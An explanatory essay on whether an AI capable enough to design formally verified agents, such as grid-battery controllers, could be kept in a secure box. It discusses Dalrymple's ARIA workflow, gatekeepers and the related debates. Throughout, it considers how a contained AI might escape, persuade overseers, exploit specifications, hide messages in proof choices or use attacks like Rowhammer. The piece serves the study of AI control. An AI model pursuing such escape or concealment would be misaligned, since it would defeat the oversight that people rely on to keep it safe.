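# The bootstrapping problem for contained AI that builds verified agents

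## How a contained AI would build verified agents

Some plans for using very capable AI assume that nobody can trust it. Developers would seal such a system, called a contained AI, inside a secured computer, or "box", so that it could affect the outside world only through a controlled output. They would give it engineering problems, and it would design special-purpose agents, which are AI systems that each do one defined job in one defined setting, such as scheduling a battery on an electricity grid. It would also supply a mathematical proof that each agent meets a written safety requirement. A small program can check such a proof, so the people who deploy the agent would not have to trust the AI that designed it.

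Designing agents and proving facts about them is difficult research. The bootstrapping problem is the worry that an AI good enough to do it may also be good enough to escape from the box, persuade the people watching it, or exploit mistakes in the safety requirement. People would then have to control a dangerous AI before it had given them the means to do so.

David Dalrymple ("davidad"), a software engineer, described a detailed workflow for this plan on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (9 January 2025). He was then running Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder.

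Dalrymple meant the plan for a "critical period" he expects in AI development, when systems will be too dangerous to connect to the internet, or even to talk to, but a serious effort could still contain them. He told the Future of Life Institute's host, Gus Docker, that today's systems mostly pose a risk of misuse, and that monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks are the right response. After the critical period, systems would be so capable that trying to contain them would be hubris, because they might discover a scientific principle that defeats the containment. His median guess was that the period would last six or seven years, but he stressed that any such guess is very uncertain.

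### World models, specifications and proofs

A grid battery gives a concrete example of the plan. All figures here are illustrative. The battery holds 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and can charge or discharge at up to 40 megawatts (MW). Every quarter of an hour, a controller uses forecasts of solar output and demand to choose a power level, aiming to store energy when it is plentiful and sell it when it is scarce. In an emergency, the grid operator may call on the battery, which must then deliver 40 MW for up to half an hour, using up to 20 MWh. After a call, the operator waits at least two hours before making another.

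The world model is a mathematical description of the setting in which the agent will act. For the battery, it contains an equation for the charge, s′ = s + u/4, where s is the current charge in MWh, u is the charging power in MW (negative for discharging) and s′ is the charge 15 minutes later. A real model would add losses, temperature and wear. The model also contains the rules for emergency calls and a description of how sunshine and demand vary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) explains why a safety proof needs a world model. Without one, a proof can cover only the controller's output for a given input, for example that it never commands more than 40 MW. Whether the battery will have enough charge left to answer an emergency call also depends on how the battery and the grid behave.

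A world model also has to represent ignorance. Weather records support probabilities, so the model can assign a probability to each cloud pattern. Nobody has good grounds for assigning one to an emergency call at six o'clock next Tuesday, so the model lists what may happen instead, and the proof has to hold for every case. Ignorance without probabilities is usually called Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple stressed its importance on the podcast. He said that if the model put one precise probability on everything, the assumed distribution would always differ from reality, and the contained AI could exploit the difference.

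The specification is a formal statement, made about the world model, of what the agent must or must not bring about. For the battery, it might require that over one year, with probability at least 99.99%, the charge stays between 10 and 90 MWh and the battery answers every emergency call in full. This specification is easy to write because engineers can measure every term in it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, also considers much harder ones, such as an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. To state that limit, someone has to define harm in the language of the model, and the model has to be able to represent what would have happened if the controller had not acted.

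A proof certificate is a machine-checkable object showing that an agent meets its specification. If we ignore chance for now, a certificate for the battery could consist of a set of states, R, and a proof of three facts: the starting state is in R, every state in R respects the limits, and the agent's next move from any state in R leads to a state in R. The battery therefore never breaks its limits. Finding a suitable R can take great ingenuity when the controller is complicated, but confirming the three facts is routine. A small trusted program, the proof checker, can do this, and it accepts a certificate only if every step is valid.

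The plan depends on this difference between finding and checking. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With ten symbols to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings a thousand symbols long, but checking one takes a single pass. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites the checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. A good searcher reduces the number of candidates by breaking a theorem into smaller ones. Two separate searches through 2⁵⁰ possibilities cover about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates, against 10³⁰ for one search through 2¹⁰⁰. Choosing the right smaller theorems is the hard part, and the reason the plan needs a very capable AI.

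A dishonest AI cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker, however able it is. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that people need to understand only the checker's code, not the system or the proof. That is enough for trusting the proof, but trusting the guarantee takes more, as they acknowledge by calling for world models that experts can interpret and audit. The checker confirms only that the theorem follows from the world model, so people must still judge whether the model resembles the grid and whether the specification covers everything its writers cared about. The checker, its hardware, the specification and the world model form the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

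### From question to design

Work on the battery begins outside the box, where people write the world model and the specification with help from AI systems weak enough to be safe to talk to. Dalrymple compared this to code review at companies such as Google, where, he said, three people sign off every piece of code. Large teams would each approve small parts of a large model. To catch omissions, he proposed using a language model, since it can roughly predict how people react to things. It could search for courses of events that satisfy the current specification but would still distress a person, and show them to the reviewers. For the battery, the search might find a controller that respects every charge limit but ruins the cells within eighteen months by cycling them without pause. The reviewers would then add a limit on wear. Dalrymple considered specifying what you want much easier than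 building it and showing that it works, though he granted that writing the specification is not trivial.

The finished problem goes into the box, and Dalrymple wants the box's security to be proven. The first proof would use semiconductor physics to show that the processor behaves as its designers intended. The second would build on the first to show that the operating system lets no information leak out or in, whatever program it runs. Security engineers call these two properties confidentiality (nothing leaks out) and integrity (nothing leaks in). For a contained AI, a breach of confidentiality is an output side channel, an unintended path by which it could signal to the outside, and a breach of integrity is an input side channel, by which it could learn things nobody meant to tell it.

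Inside the box, the AI looks for a design and a proof that the design meets the specification. For the battery, the question might be which controller of a stated form meets the specification at the lowest expected cost to the grid. The AI can experiment freely against the world model. It can train and discard networks or try thousands of intermediate theorems, and the box keeps all of this from the outside world.

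When the AI has an answer, a checker inside the box tests the proof. If the proof passes, only the design leaves the box, and nothing leaves if it fails. Dalrymple would keep the proof inside because a theorem has many valid proofs, and an AI that can choose among them can hide a message in its choice, which is called steganography. For the same reason, he wants the design to be provably the only correct answer to the question. For people who doubt a single checker inside the box, he suggested sending the proof in encrypted form to five other computing clusters around the world. Each would run its own implementation of the checker in a secure enclave, and the operators would then destroy the proof.

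Capable models still make things up, and the check catches these honest errors. Dalrymple expects few such errors from an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and he puts more weight on two other benefits. First, the check gives people a reason for confidence that they would otherwise lack, since they would struggle to tell a reliable AI from a scheming one by its answers. Second, it leaves the AI little room to steer the world, because the AI can only work out the details of a mathematical object that people defined when they posed the question.

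Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on containment, because a valid guarantee for a finished agent holds wherever the design came from. But the guarantee doesn't cover the AI that produced the design. Containment is meant to prevent that AI from doing harm by some other route while it works.

### The gatekeeper and the induction argument

Dalrymple left the contained AI free to find other architectures, but he expects the design that leaves the box to have three parts. A large neural network does the main task, which for the battery means trading energy. A backup controller, a much smaller network, has the sole job of keeping the battery safe. Between the large network and the battery stands the gatekeeper, which checks the agent's actions as it runs and hands over to the backup controller when safety is in doubt. (In his 2024 thesis Dalrymple used "gatekeeper" for the entire workflow.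 On the podcast he used it for this runtime check.)

The gatekeeper would have to check more than whether the next state is within the limits. Suppose the battery holds 36 MWh and the network proposes to discharge at 40 MW because the price is high. After a quarter of an hour the charge would be 26 MWh, which is above the floor of 10 MWh. But if the operator called then, the battery would have to deliver 20 MWh, which would leave it at 6 MWh, below the floor.

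The gatekeeper checks whether the next state is recoverable, meaning that the backup controller could still keep to the specification from there. When a call may come at any time, a charge between 30 and 90 MWh is recoverable, because a full call starting from 30 leaves exactly 10. (During a call, and in the two quiet hours after it, lower charges can also be recoverable, since the backup controller has time to recharge.) The network's proposal would lower the charge to 26 MWh, so the gatekeeper rejects it, and the backup controller takes over and holds the charge at 36. The backup controller can still keep to the specification because the check at the previous step established that the current state would be recoverable.

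That last point is the key step in an argument by mathematical induction. Let R now be the set of recoverable states. The battery starts in R. At each step, the gatekeeper allows the network's action only if it can show that the probability of leaving R is at most some tiny number δ. Otherwise the backup controller acts, and the proof from inside the box has already shown that its actions also lead out of R with probability at most δ. So whichever controller acts, a battery in R at one step is still in R at the next with probability at least 1 − δ. Over n steps, the probability that it never leaves R is at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nδ. A year contains 35,040 quarter-hours. If δ is one in a billion, the probability of leaving R during the year is at most about 0.0035%, below the 0.01% that the specification allows.

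The bound holds relative to the world model even if the large network is clumsy or hostile. Dalrymple keeps the check at run time because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so nobody could verify in advance what the network would do in each of them. Engineers can prove beforehand that a check at every step will keep the agent in R, and the gatekeeper then handles only the states that come up.

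Control engineers already use a similar arrangement called Simplex, in which a trusted baseline controller backs up an untrusted advanced one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows both controllers to be unverified. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) A decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has shown to be safe forever, such as steering a car to the roadside and stopping. At each step the advanced controller proposes a command, and the baseline controller builds a full sequence that begins with it. If the module can show that the new sequence is safe under every possible disturbance, it replaces the stored one. If it cannot, or if it runs out of time, it continues with the stored sequence. A short induction on the number of steps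 proves that the system stays safe. In one case study, neural networks steered two F-16 aircraft into a collision without the decision module. With it, they flew 15 aircraft across a circle while keeping them at least 1,500 feet apart.

Mehmood and colleagues prove safety in the worst case, whereas Dalrymple's gatekeeper works with probabilities. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) is closer to Dalrymple's approach, describing a supervisor that guarantees a probability of safety while an unverified controller does the task. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a gatekeeper that rejected every proposal would leave the battery at 50 MWh, safe but earning nothing. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the decision module never interferes. The advanced controller must propose only commands from which recovery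 is possible, and both the baseline controller and the decision module must be optimal. Real components will fall short of these conditions, and each shortfall will reduce performance somewhat.

All these results assume an accurate model of the system. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance of a modelling error is at most ε per step, an agent that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. If ε is one in a million for the battery, the assurance for a year drops to about 96.6%. Modelling error then allows a failure probability roughly a thousand times larger than the gatekeeper's own bound does. For an agent like this, extra effort would be better spent on improving the world model than on reducing δ.

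### The history of the programme

By December 2022 Dalrymple had posted an early sketch of his ideas, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It separated three jobs that a single AI system often does together: modelling the world and finding out what people want, planning with that model, and acting in real time. One top-level policy might run for decades, assigning short tasks to narrower systems, and would first build planetary-scale infrastructure to end the period of acute AI risk. Dalrymple listed the hypotheses the plan relied on, including that people could understand a sufficiently accurate world model, and argued that if any were false, this would become clear before deployment. A commenter summarising the plan noted that "something untrusted and quite capable needs to search for proofs".

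In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note calling the sketch largely outdated. His thesis for ARIA, first published that February, had replaced the single far-reaching agent with many narrow ones. It divided the work into three parts: languages and tools for writing models, specifications and certificates; machine learning to use them; and applications such as power dispatch and clinical trials. ARIA set aside £18 million for a single organisation with strong security and governance to do the machine-learning part. Dalrymple also hoped that useful verified agents would give companies and states a reason to delay building superintelligence. When Docker asked in January 2025 how much of the stack existed, Dalrymple called it mostly theoretical. About 57 mathematicians were working on the theory, and he hoped for a demonstration around 2028.

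ARIA changed direction before then. In an interview of 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected, and that he now thought they would soon acquire by default many of the skills the machine-learning team was supposed to develop. ARIA's list of funded projects shows that part of the programme as cancelled, and the money went into tools. ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, the category that includes battery controllers, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had refuted an assumption behind the original applications work, that developers might keep high-risk AI out of general circulation.

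Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, took over from Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. Her May 2026 thesis, which reuses the title *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason for the change: timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. Ammann keeps much of the technical core. She still wants certificates that are far easier to check than to find, and for some applications she describes a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup. But she replaces the sealed AI with fleets of AI agents working with open-source tools. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. ARIA is spending £22 million of the programme's £59 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

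Nobody has built the full sealed workflow, and ARIA cancelled the part of its programme meant to develop a general-purpose version. Several components exist separately, but combining them around a highly capable AI is still a proposal. Small proof checkers and Simplex controllers work today, and Ammann cites the formally verified seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

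### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who co-authored the 2024 framework with Dalrymple, proposed relying on proofs from untrusted AI. In their scheme, AI discovers useful algorithms and writes them as proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula introduced in his 1998 doctoral thesis. Such code comes with a machine-checkable proof of its own compliance, and secure hardware would run nothing else. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

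Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme differs from Dalrymple's in where the proof goes. In proof-carrying code, the proof goes with the code to every machine that might run it, so that each machine can check it. Dalrymple keeps the proof in the box or destroys it, because it could carry a hidden message. The schemes also differ in where the protection goes. Tegmark and Omohundro put theirs into chips, laboratories and drones all over the world, which have to withstand hostile AI wherever it is running, while Dalrymple puts much of his around one AI.

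Tegmark and Omohundro also disagree with Dalrymple about neural networks. They expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of these networks look too messy to verify. They would have AI turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. With Dalrymple's gatekeeper, the network can stay as it is, because the safety argument doesn't depend on its inner workings.

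Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need at least human-level general intelligence to turn its learned skills into code, since humans are the only species that can put their own know-how into symbols fairly well. Some researchers think it will be too late by the time AI reaches that level. As an alternative, Tegmark and Omohundro propose having a second AI study the first one's trained network from the outside and extract its algorithms, a task for the young field of mechanistic interpretability. They do not say how capable the second AI would have to be.

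## The bootstrapping argument and its premises

The worry that AI will be able to do the necessary research only once it is already dangerous applies to Dalrymple's plan as much as to Tegmark and Omohundro's. For a contained AI, it amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. To do the research that yields verified agents, an AI needs at least the required capability.
2. An AI with at least the dangerous capability can defeat the limits on it, by escaping from the box, persuading its overseers or exploiting the specification.
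3. The required capability is not below the dangerous capability.
4. An AI that can defeat its limits may do so.

It follows that any AI capable enough to do the research can also get around the limits meant to contain it, and may do so.

Premises 1 and 2 are close to definitions. The required capability is the lowest level of ability at which an AI can do the research, and the dangerous capability is the lowest level at which it can defeat a given set of limits. The premises' only empirical claim is that these thresholds exist, meaning that an AI that reaches one keeps that ability as it improves. Premise 3 is wholly empirical, and most of the disagreement is about it. Premise 4 is also empirical, because it depends on the goals that training gives the AI, but it claims only that the AI "may" act. Anyone who builds a box already accepts this, because a developer who could rule out an escape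 attempt would not need the box.

### The safe range

If r is the required capability and d is the dangerous capability, the safe range is every capability level c with r ≤ c < d. The range is empty exactly when r ≥ d. This includes r = d, because an AI at that level can both do the research and defeat its limits.

"Can defeat" also needs a probability. Suppose an AI has a one in a thousand chance of getting past its limits each time it works on a problem. Many people would call the AI contained if it worked on only one problem. But over a thousand problems, if the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets past its limits at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The value of d therefore depends on how much risk people will accept and how much work they want from the AI.

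The required capability varies with the task, and the dangerous capability varies with the limits. An AI needs only one way out, so d is the lowest level at which any of the three routes works. Take an imaginary scale from 0 to 100. An AI could persuade overseers who read its messages at level 40, exploit the specification at 60 and escape from the box at 70, which makes d equal to 40. If the overseers stop reading anything the AI writes, persuasion might take a level of 90. Then d rises to 60, where exploiting the specification becomes the easiest route, and strengthening the walls of the box would not raise it any further. Here are the resulting safe ranges for three jobs, again with invented figures:

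| Job for the verified agent | Overseers read the AI's messages (d = 40) | Overseers read nothing (d = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling one battery (r = 30) | 30 to just below 40 | 30 to just below 60 |
| Running a bioreactor that makes antibodies (r = 55) | Empty | 55 to just below 60 |
| Balancing a national grid (r = 65) | Empty | Empty |

(In practice each job has its own specification, and some specifications are easier to exploit than others, so d would also differ from row to row.)

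To reject the whole plan, a critic has to defend premise 3 for every worthwhile task and every set of limits that developers could feasibly impose, because one worthwhile task with a non-empty range is enough to support the plan. Success on that task would not carry over to harder ones.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar zone, the "sweet spot", in *AI for AI safety* (2025). AIs in this zone can radically improve humanity's ability to handle the risks of AI, but countermeasures leave them no option with a non-trivial chance of disempowering humanity. Both ends of his zone are higher than those of the battery's safe range, because a battery controller doesn't radically improve anyone's safety, and an AI might escape its box without being able to take over the world.

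Carlsmith expects different tasks to have different sweet spots. For instance, AI might be able to help countries coordinate before it can do research on aligning other AIs. Better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and AIs can help build them. But he doesn't assume that a sweet spot exists, and he notes that AIs might become able to disempower humanity before they can help. He adds that a sweet spot could be wasted if AI progress passes through it too quickly, or if developers fail to get useful work out of AIs that are capable of it.

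### Strong at proofs, weak at persuasion

Using a single scale means assuming that all of an AI's abilities rise together. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay called this "obviously an oversimplification" but reasonable for a toy model, and Carlsmith replied that he had chosen simplicity over subtlety.

A more realistic description would give each AI separate skill levels for proving theorems, breaking into computers and persuading people. The research requires a certain level of proving, and the limits fail above a certain level of hacking or persuasion. In theory, an AI could always be good enough at proving to do the research but too weak at hacking and persuasion to defeat its limits, such as a brilliant prover that knows nothing about people or computer security. Premise 3 then becomes the claim that any AI that developers could build with enough skill for the research would also be good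 enough at hacking or persuasion to defeat its limits.

*Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, 2025), written at the research group Convergence Analysis, calls the desirable region the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities". Mateusz conjectures that AIs in this zone could safely deliver the main benefits of superintelligence. The supporting evidence is that AIs are often strong in some abilities and weak in others. OpenAI's o1 model could answer PhD-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses, even after someone had explained how. It also did worse than the older GPT-4o on some tests of language understanding. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very good at one valuable task and poses no catastrophic threat by itself.

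This is weak evidence for a safe range. The o1 results date from early 2025, and an AI that blunders at noughts and crosses could still be good at hacking. AlphaFold shows that great skill can be narrow, but it doesn't invent controllers or prove theorems about them.

How far one ability can be separated from another probably depends on which two they are. Mateusz lists required and forbidden capabilities for several jobs. An AI that searches for new drugs has to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, and it should be bad at modelling human psychology and copying itself to other machines. The required and forbidden skills hardly overlap, and developers could leave politics and society out of its training data. An AI software engineer has to write good software but must be unable to plant backdoors or escape from its computer. For that job, the required and forbidden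 skills are nearly the same.

Research on verified agents resembles both jobs. Proving that a battery stays charged takes no insight into people, but proving that an operating system leaks nothing means examining every way it might leak, and an AI would need much of that knowledge to escape. A single scale is therefore more likely to mislead about persuasion than about escape.

### The 2010 exchange on verification

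LessWrong commenters were already arguing about a version of this plan in December 2010, under Paul Christiano's post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. Christiano proposed running a hostile superintelligence in encrypted form and asking it to design a "certifiably friendly" AI, meaning one that an automatic test could confirm to be good for humanity. The operators would destroy the hostile AI before testing its design, and would run the design only if it passed.

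Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the plan depended on a very unlikely situation. People would have to be able to build a hostile superintelligence, and to prove a mind friendly even if such a superintelligence had made it, while still being unable to build a friendly AI directly. Yudkowsky had in mind a different use of proofs, in which trusted people would start with a fairly simple AI, and it would prove, before each change to itself, that the change preserved their intentions. Such proofs cannot show that a finished mind is friendly if its maker had no good intentions to preserve. Yudkowsky expected that to need considerably stronger techniques.

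Christiano replied that people were very unlikely to build a friendly AI before a hostile one, and that Yudkowsky underestimated how much changes when a superintelligence writes the proof. People would need a formal language that can express friendliness and in which a superhuman mind can find the proof, but they would no longer need to know how to prove a mind friendly themselves. He conceded that developing such a language might be as hard as the original problem, because friendliness is so difficult to define formally.

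Another commenter sided with Yudkowsky and pointed out that nobody ever made space suits for horses, because by the time people could reach the Moon they also had electric rovers. On this view, anyone who understood friendliness and intelligence well enough to check a friendly AI could build one. A sceptic answered that people might learn to build AI long before they understood friendliness, which was the outcome Yudkowsky feared. The thread also made clear that the test could reject any number of good designs but must never accept a bad one, since the AI would search for the cases that the test gets wrong.

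Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a plan to verify a general mind but much weaker against a plan to verify a battery controller, because engineers can write down what the battery must do without knowing the best way to do it. Christiano's post also suggests this narrower use, asking the AI to solve a problem with a single, verifiably correct solution, as Dalrymple later proposed. One participant in the comments recommended giving the AI only subproblems with a secure proof procedure, but another expected such subproblems to be rare.

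None of this refutes premise 3. A checkable proof reduces what people have to understand and stops the AI from passing off a false theorem. But it can only raise the capability the AI needs, because the AI has to find a design and also prove that it meets the specification.

### Yudkowsky's case against weak systems

In June 2022 Yudkowsky made a broader argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He objects to the common suggestion of using AI only for some job that sounds safe. He argues that the job may require powerful thinking, which is not "passively safe", his term for something that is harmless because it is weak, like a sponge. More often, he writes, doing the job would not stop someone else from building a lethal AI six months later. He thinks only a very large feat would stop them, and that any AI capable of it would be too powerful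 to be passively safe.

He also doubts that developers can keep an AI's useful abilities and leave out the dangerous ones. An algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and he expects the best problem-solving algorithms to generalise similarly to problems that people would rather the AI not solve. The builders of a useful AI would therefore be running something able to kill everyone and relying on its design to prevent that. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

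Yudkowsky's case falls short of defending premise 3 because it concerns only AIs that are safe through weakness alone, and the level of capability at which an AI becomes dangerous also depends on the limits around it. The routes to disaster he lists for MIRI include breaking into the internet, building a smarter AI on hacked machines and manipulating people through a two-way channel. Dalrymple's box, if it worked, would block all of these. Yudkowsky could also accept that the safe range exists for an easy task such as scheduling a battery, but object that a well-run battery does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

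Dalrymple agrees with Yudkowsky about the capabilities required. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which he published in August 2023, includes the problem that "pivotal processes", meaning efforts to change the world's prospects of surviving AI, require dangerous capabilities. Dalrymple accepts that they will, but he wanted to contain the AI's power and restrict its use without making the AI itself weaker. He relied on verified software isolation, checked proof certificates and limits on the complexity of any plan that leaves the box. "Dangerous" in his list means dangerous to an unprotected world. An AI can be dangerous in that sense and still be unable to defeat a particular set of limits, so Dalrymple can accept that the capabilities are dangerous and reject premise 3.

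Few researchers have worked on the problem directly. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey that adapts Dalrymple's list, calls the problem a catch-22 and counts one research agenda that addresses it, compared with 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values.

### Must there be a middle band?

A common reply to Yudkowsky is that there must be a middle band of capability where AI is useful but can still be contained. A very weak AI cannot get out of a box, and a sufficiently strong one can get out of any box. The reply assumes that AI becomes able to do useful research before it becomes able to escape.

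But the reply gives no reason why AI would become useful before it becomes uncontainable. It shows at most that the two happen at different levels. On the imaginary scale, AI might become useful at 30 and uncontainable at 60, or uncontainable at 30 and useful at 60. Both cases have a middle band, but in the second, the AIs in that band can escape and cannot yet do the research.

One argument for the favourable order appeals to evolution. Our ancestors long had to guard against liars, but they never had to prove theorems. An AI that improved evenly at everything should therefore overtake people at mathematics well before it does at deception. It might do decades' worth of excellent mathematics and still be unable to sneak a subtle flaw past the experts who check its work.

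This is some reason for optimism about persuasion, although people fall for crude deceptions every day and AI's abilities may not improve evenly. It doesn't apply to escape, because evolution did not prepare people to secure computers. An AI with great engineering ability could well understand attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly accesses memory cells to change data in nearby cells that it isn't allowed to modify. The AI becomes dangerous once it can use the easiest route out, so it would not help that it learned to persuade late if it learned to escape early.

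For some tasks the safe range certainly exists. Mehmood and colleagues proved their aircraft safe without a superhuman AI, and an ordinary program that searches for a certificate has no ability to escape. Premise 3 is therefore false as a claim about every task. The question remains open for the tasks that make the plan attractive, where people cannot find the design or the proof without a far more capable AI. For those tasks, the middle-band reply shows only that a safe range might exist. Showing that it does exist would require an AI that does the research and good evidence that it cannot defeat its limits. A record without escapes would not be enough, because the AI may never have tried to escape.

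### Dalrymple's three phases

Dalrymple divides AI development into three phases, on the assumption that useful, containable AI will come before uncontainable AI. The first is today's phase of misuse risks. The second is the critical period, for which he designed his plan. The third is an endgame in which containment is hopeless and people would need what he calls ambitious alignment, which means an AI that behaves well in any situation.

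On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he explained how he reached his median guess of six or seven years for the critical period, when AI is much smarter than the best humans but not smarter than "all of humanity put together at 100x speed". He estimated that those levels are six or seven orders of magnitude apart in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He assumed, as a pessimistic approximation, that effective compute grows tenfold each year on the default path.

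Both numbers are rough. If effective compute grew a hundredfold each year, the same six or seven orders of magnitude would take only three to three and a half years. That distance is harder to estimate. Eight billion people working at 100 times normal speed would do the work of 800 billion, which is almost twelve orders of magnitude more than one person. A figure of six or seven requires further assumptions about where the period begins and how compute turns into ability.

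The estimate also cannot be evidence that the safe range exists, because Dalrymple defines the critical period partly by the possibility of containment. He argues separately that an AI able to do research on general AI, and so improve itself, should also be able to do research on special-purpose agents. If he is right, the required capability is no higher than the level needed for self-improvement. But Yudkowsky counts self-improvement among the ways an AI becomes lethal, so a safe range exists at that level only if the box can hold an AI that can improve itself.

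If verified agents persuaded developers to wait, as Dalrymple hoped, the critical period could last longer. He argued that waiting could be in everyone's interest for about 12 years, even for people who discount the future at 5% a year, provided developers could confirm that others were waiting too.

By mid-2026 he had given up on that hope, though he still thought containers could work. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he said that people could build containers that a superintelligence could not escape for at least another 20 or 30 years, with new physics as the eventual worry. This estimate assumed a determined effort, whereas his earlier estimate of six or seven years was for how long default progress would take to reach uncontainable AI. Even so, he now seemed to set the dangerous level of capability higher than he had in 2025, when he thought it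 would be hubris to try to contain the most powerful systems. But he said on the podcast that the method would have needed to be ready by then to keep a dangerous superintelligence from being deployed. He also no longer thought that governments and companies would agree to use it, partly because China was trying to end its dependence on foreign chip-making machines, which made a mutual slowdown much harder to sustain.

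## How much capability the research needs

An AI that builds verified agents has up to four jobs: modelling the setting, stating the specification, finding a design and finding the proof. If it does all four, it must be capable enough for the hardest one. People can lower that requirement by doing a job themselves, as in Dalrymple's plan, where they provide the world model and the specification.

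AI tends to improve fastest at work that a machine can grade. Companies train models on such work by trial and error, using the grades as feedback. Metz describes this in *Cyber Defence* for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A proof checker gives a definite verdict, and a simulator can score a design against the world model, but no program can confirm that a specification matches what its writers meant. This is probably why AI has advanced furthest with proofs.

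### Finding proofs

To find a long proof, an AI has to choose intermediate theorems, prove each one and notice when an approach is hopeless. It doesn't have to do this reliably. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof-writing suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. Wrong attempts waste only time and computing power.

In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the software-assurance company Galois found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed an expert to guide it as a "project manager".

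By October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses small test programs to feed software unusual inputs and see whether it crashes. Such a test covers only the inputs that someone has tried. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem that the program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small trusted core of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them.

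Claude wrote no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz-test programs in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines for 123 libraries, or about 1.5 million lines per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). For comparison, experts spent 20 person-years verifying the seL4 microkernel, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of C.

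The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, whereas Claude proved only that programs don't crash. Claude's proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Claude had to patch bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything about them, and EconoTimes notes that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove safe. Still, going from years for one kernel to a few weeks for 123 libraries is a very large change.

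A proof of this sort covers only the code it is about. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested an implementation of the zlib compression format that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. The test found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code the verified program runs on. Nobody had proved anything about the runtime, which was part of the trusted base.

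Proofs about software are long, but few of their steps need new ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, needed ideas that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 150 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the broadcaster TPR, Alpöge said that Claude had far outpaced him near the end and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

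The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the library. Volunteers had copied the statement of the hypothesis into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the library compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof. A shorter version, with 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it too.

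Dalrymple's plan relies on this difference between finding and checking. Finding the proof took six weeks, more than two thousand times as long as the 28 minutes needed to check it. People could also trust the result before they understood it. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he did not understand the proof yet, but that the computer is "way pickier than I am".

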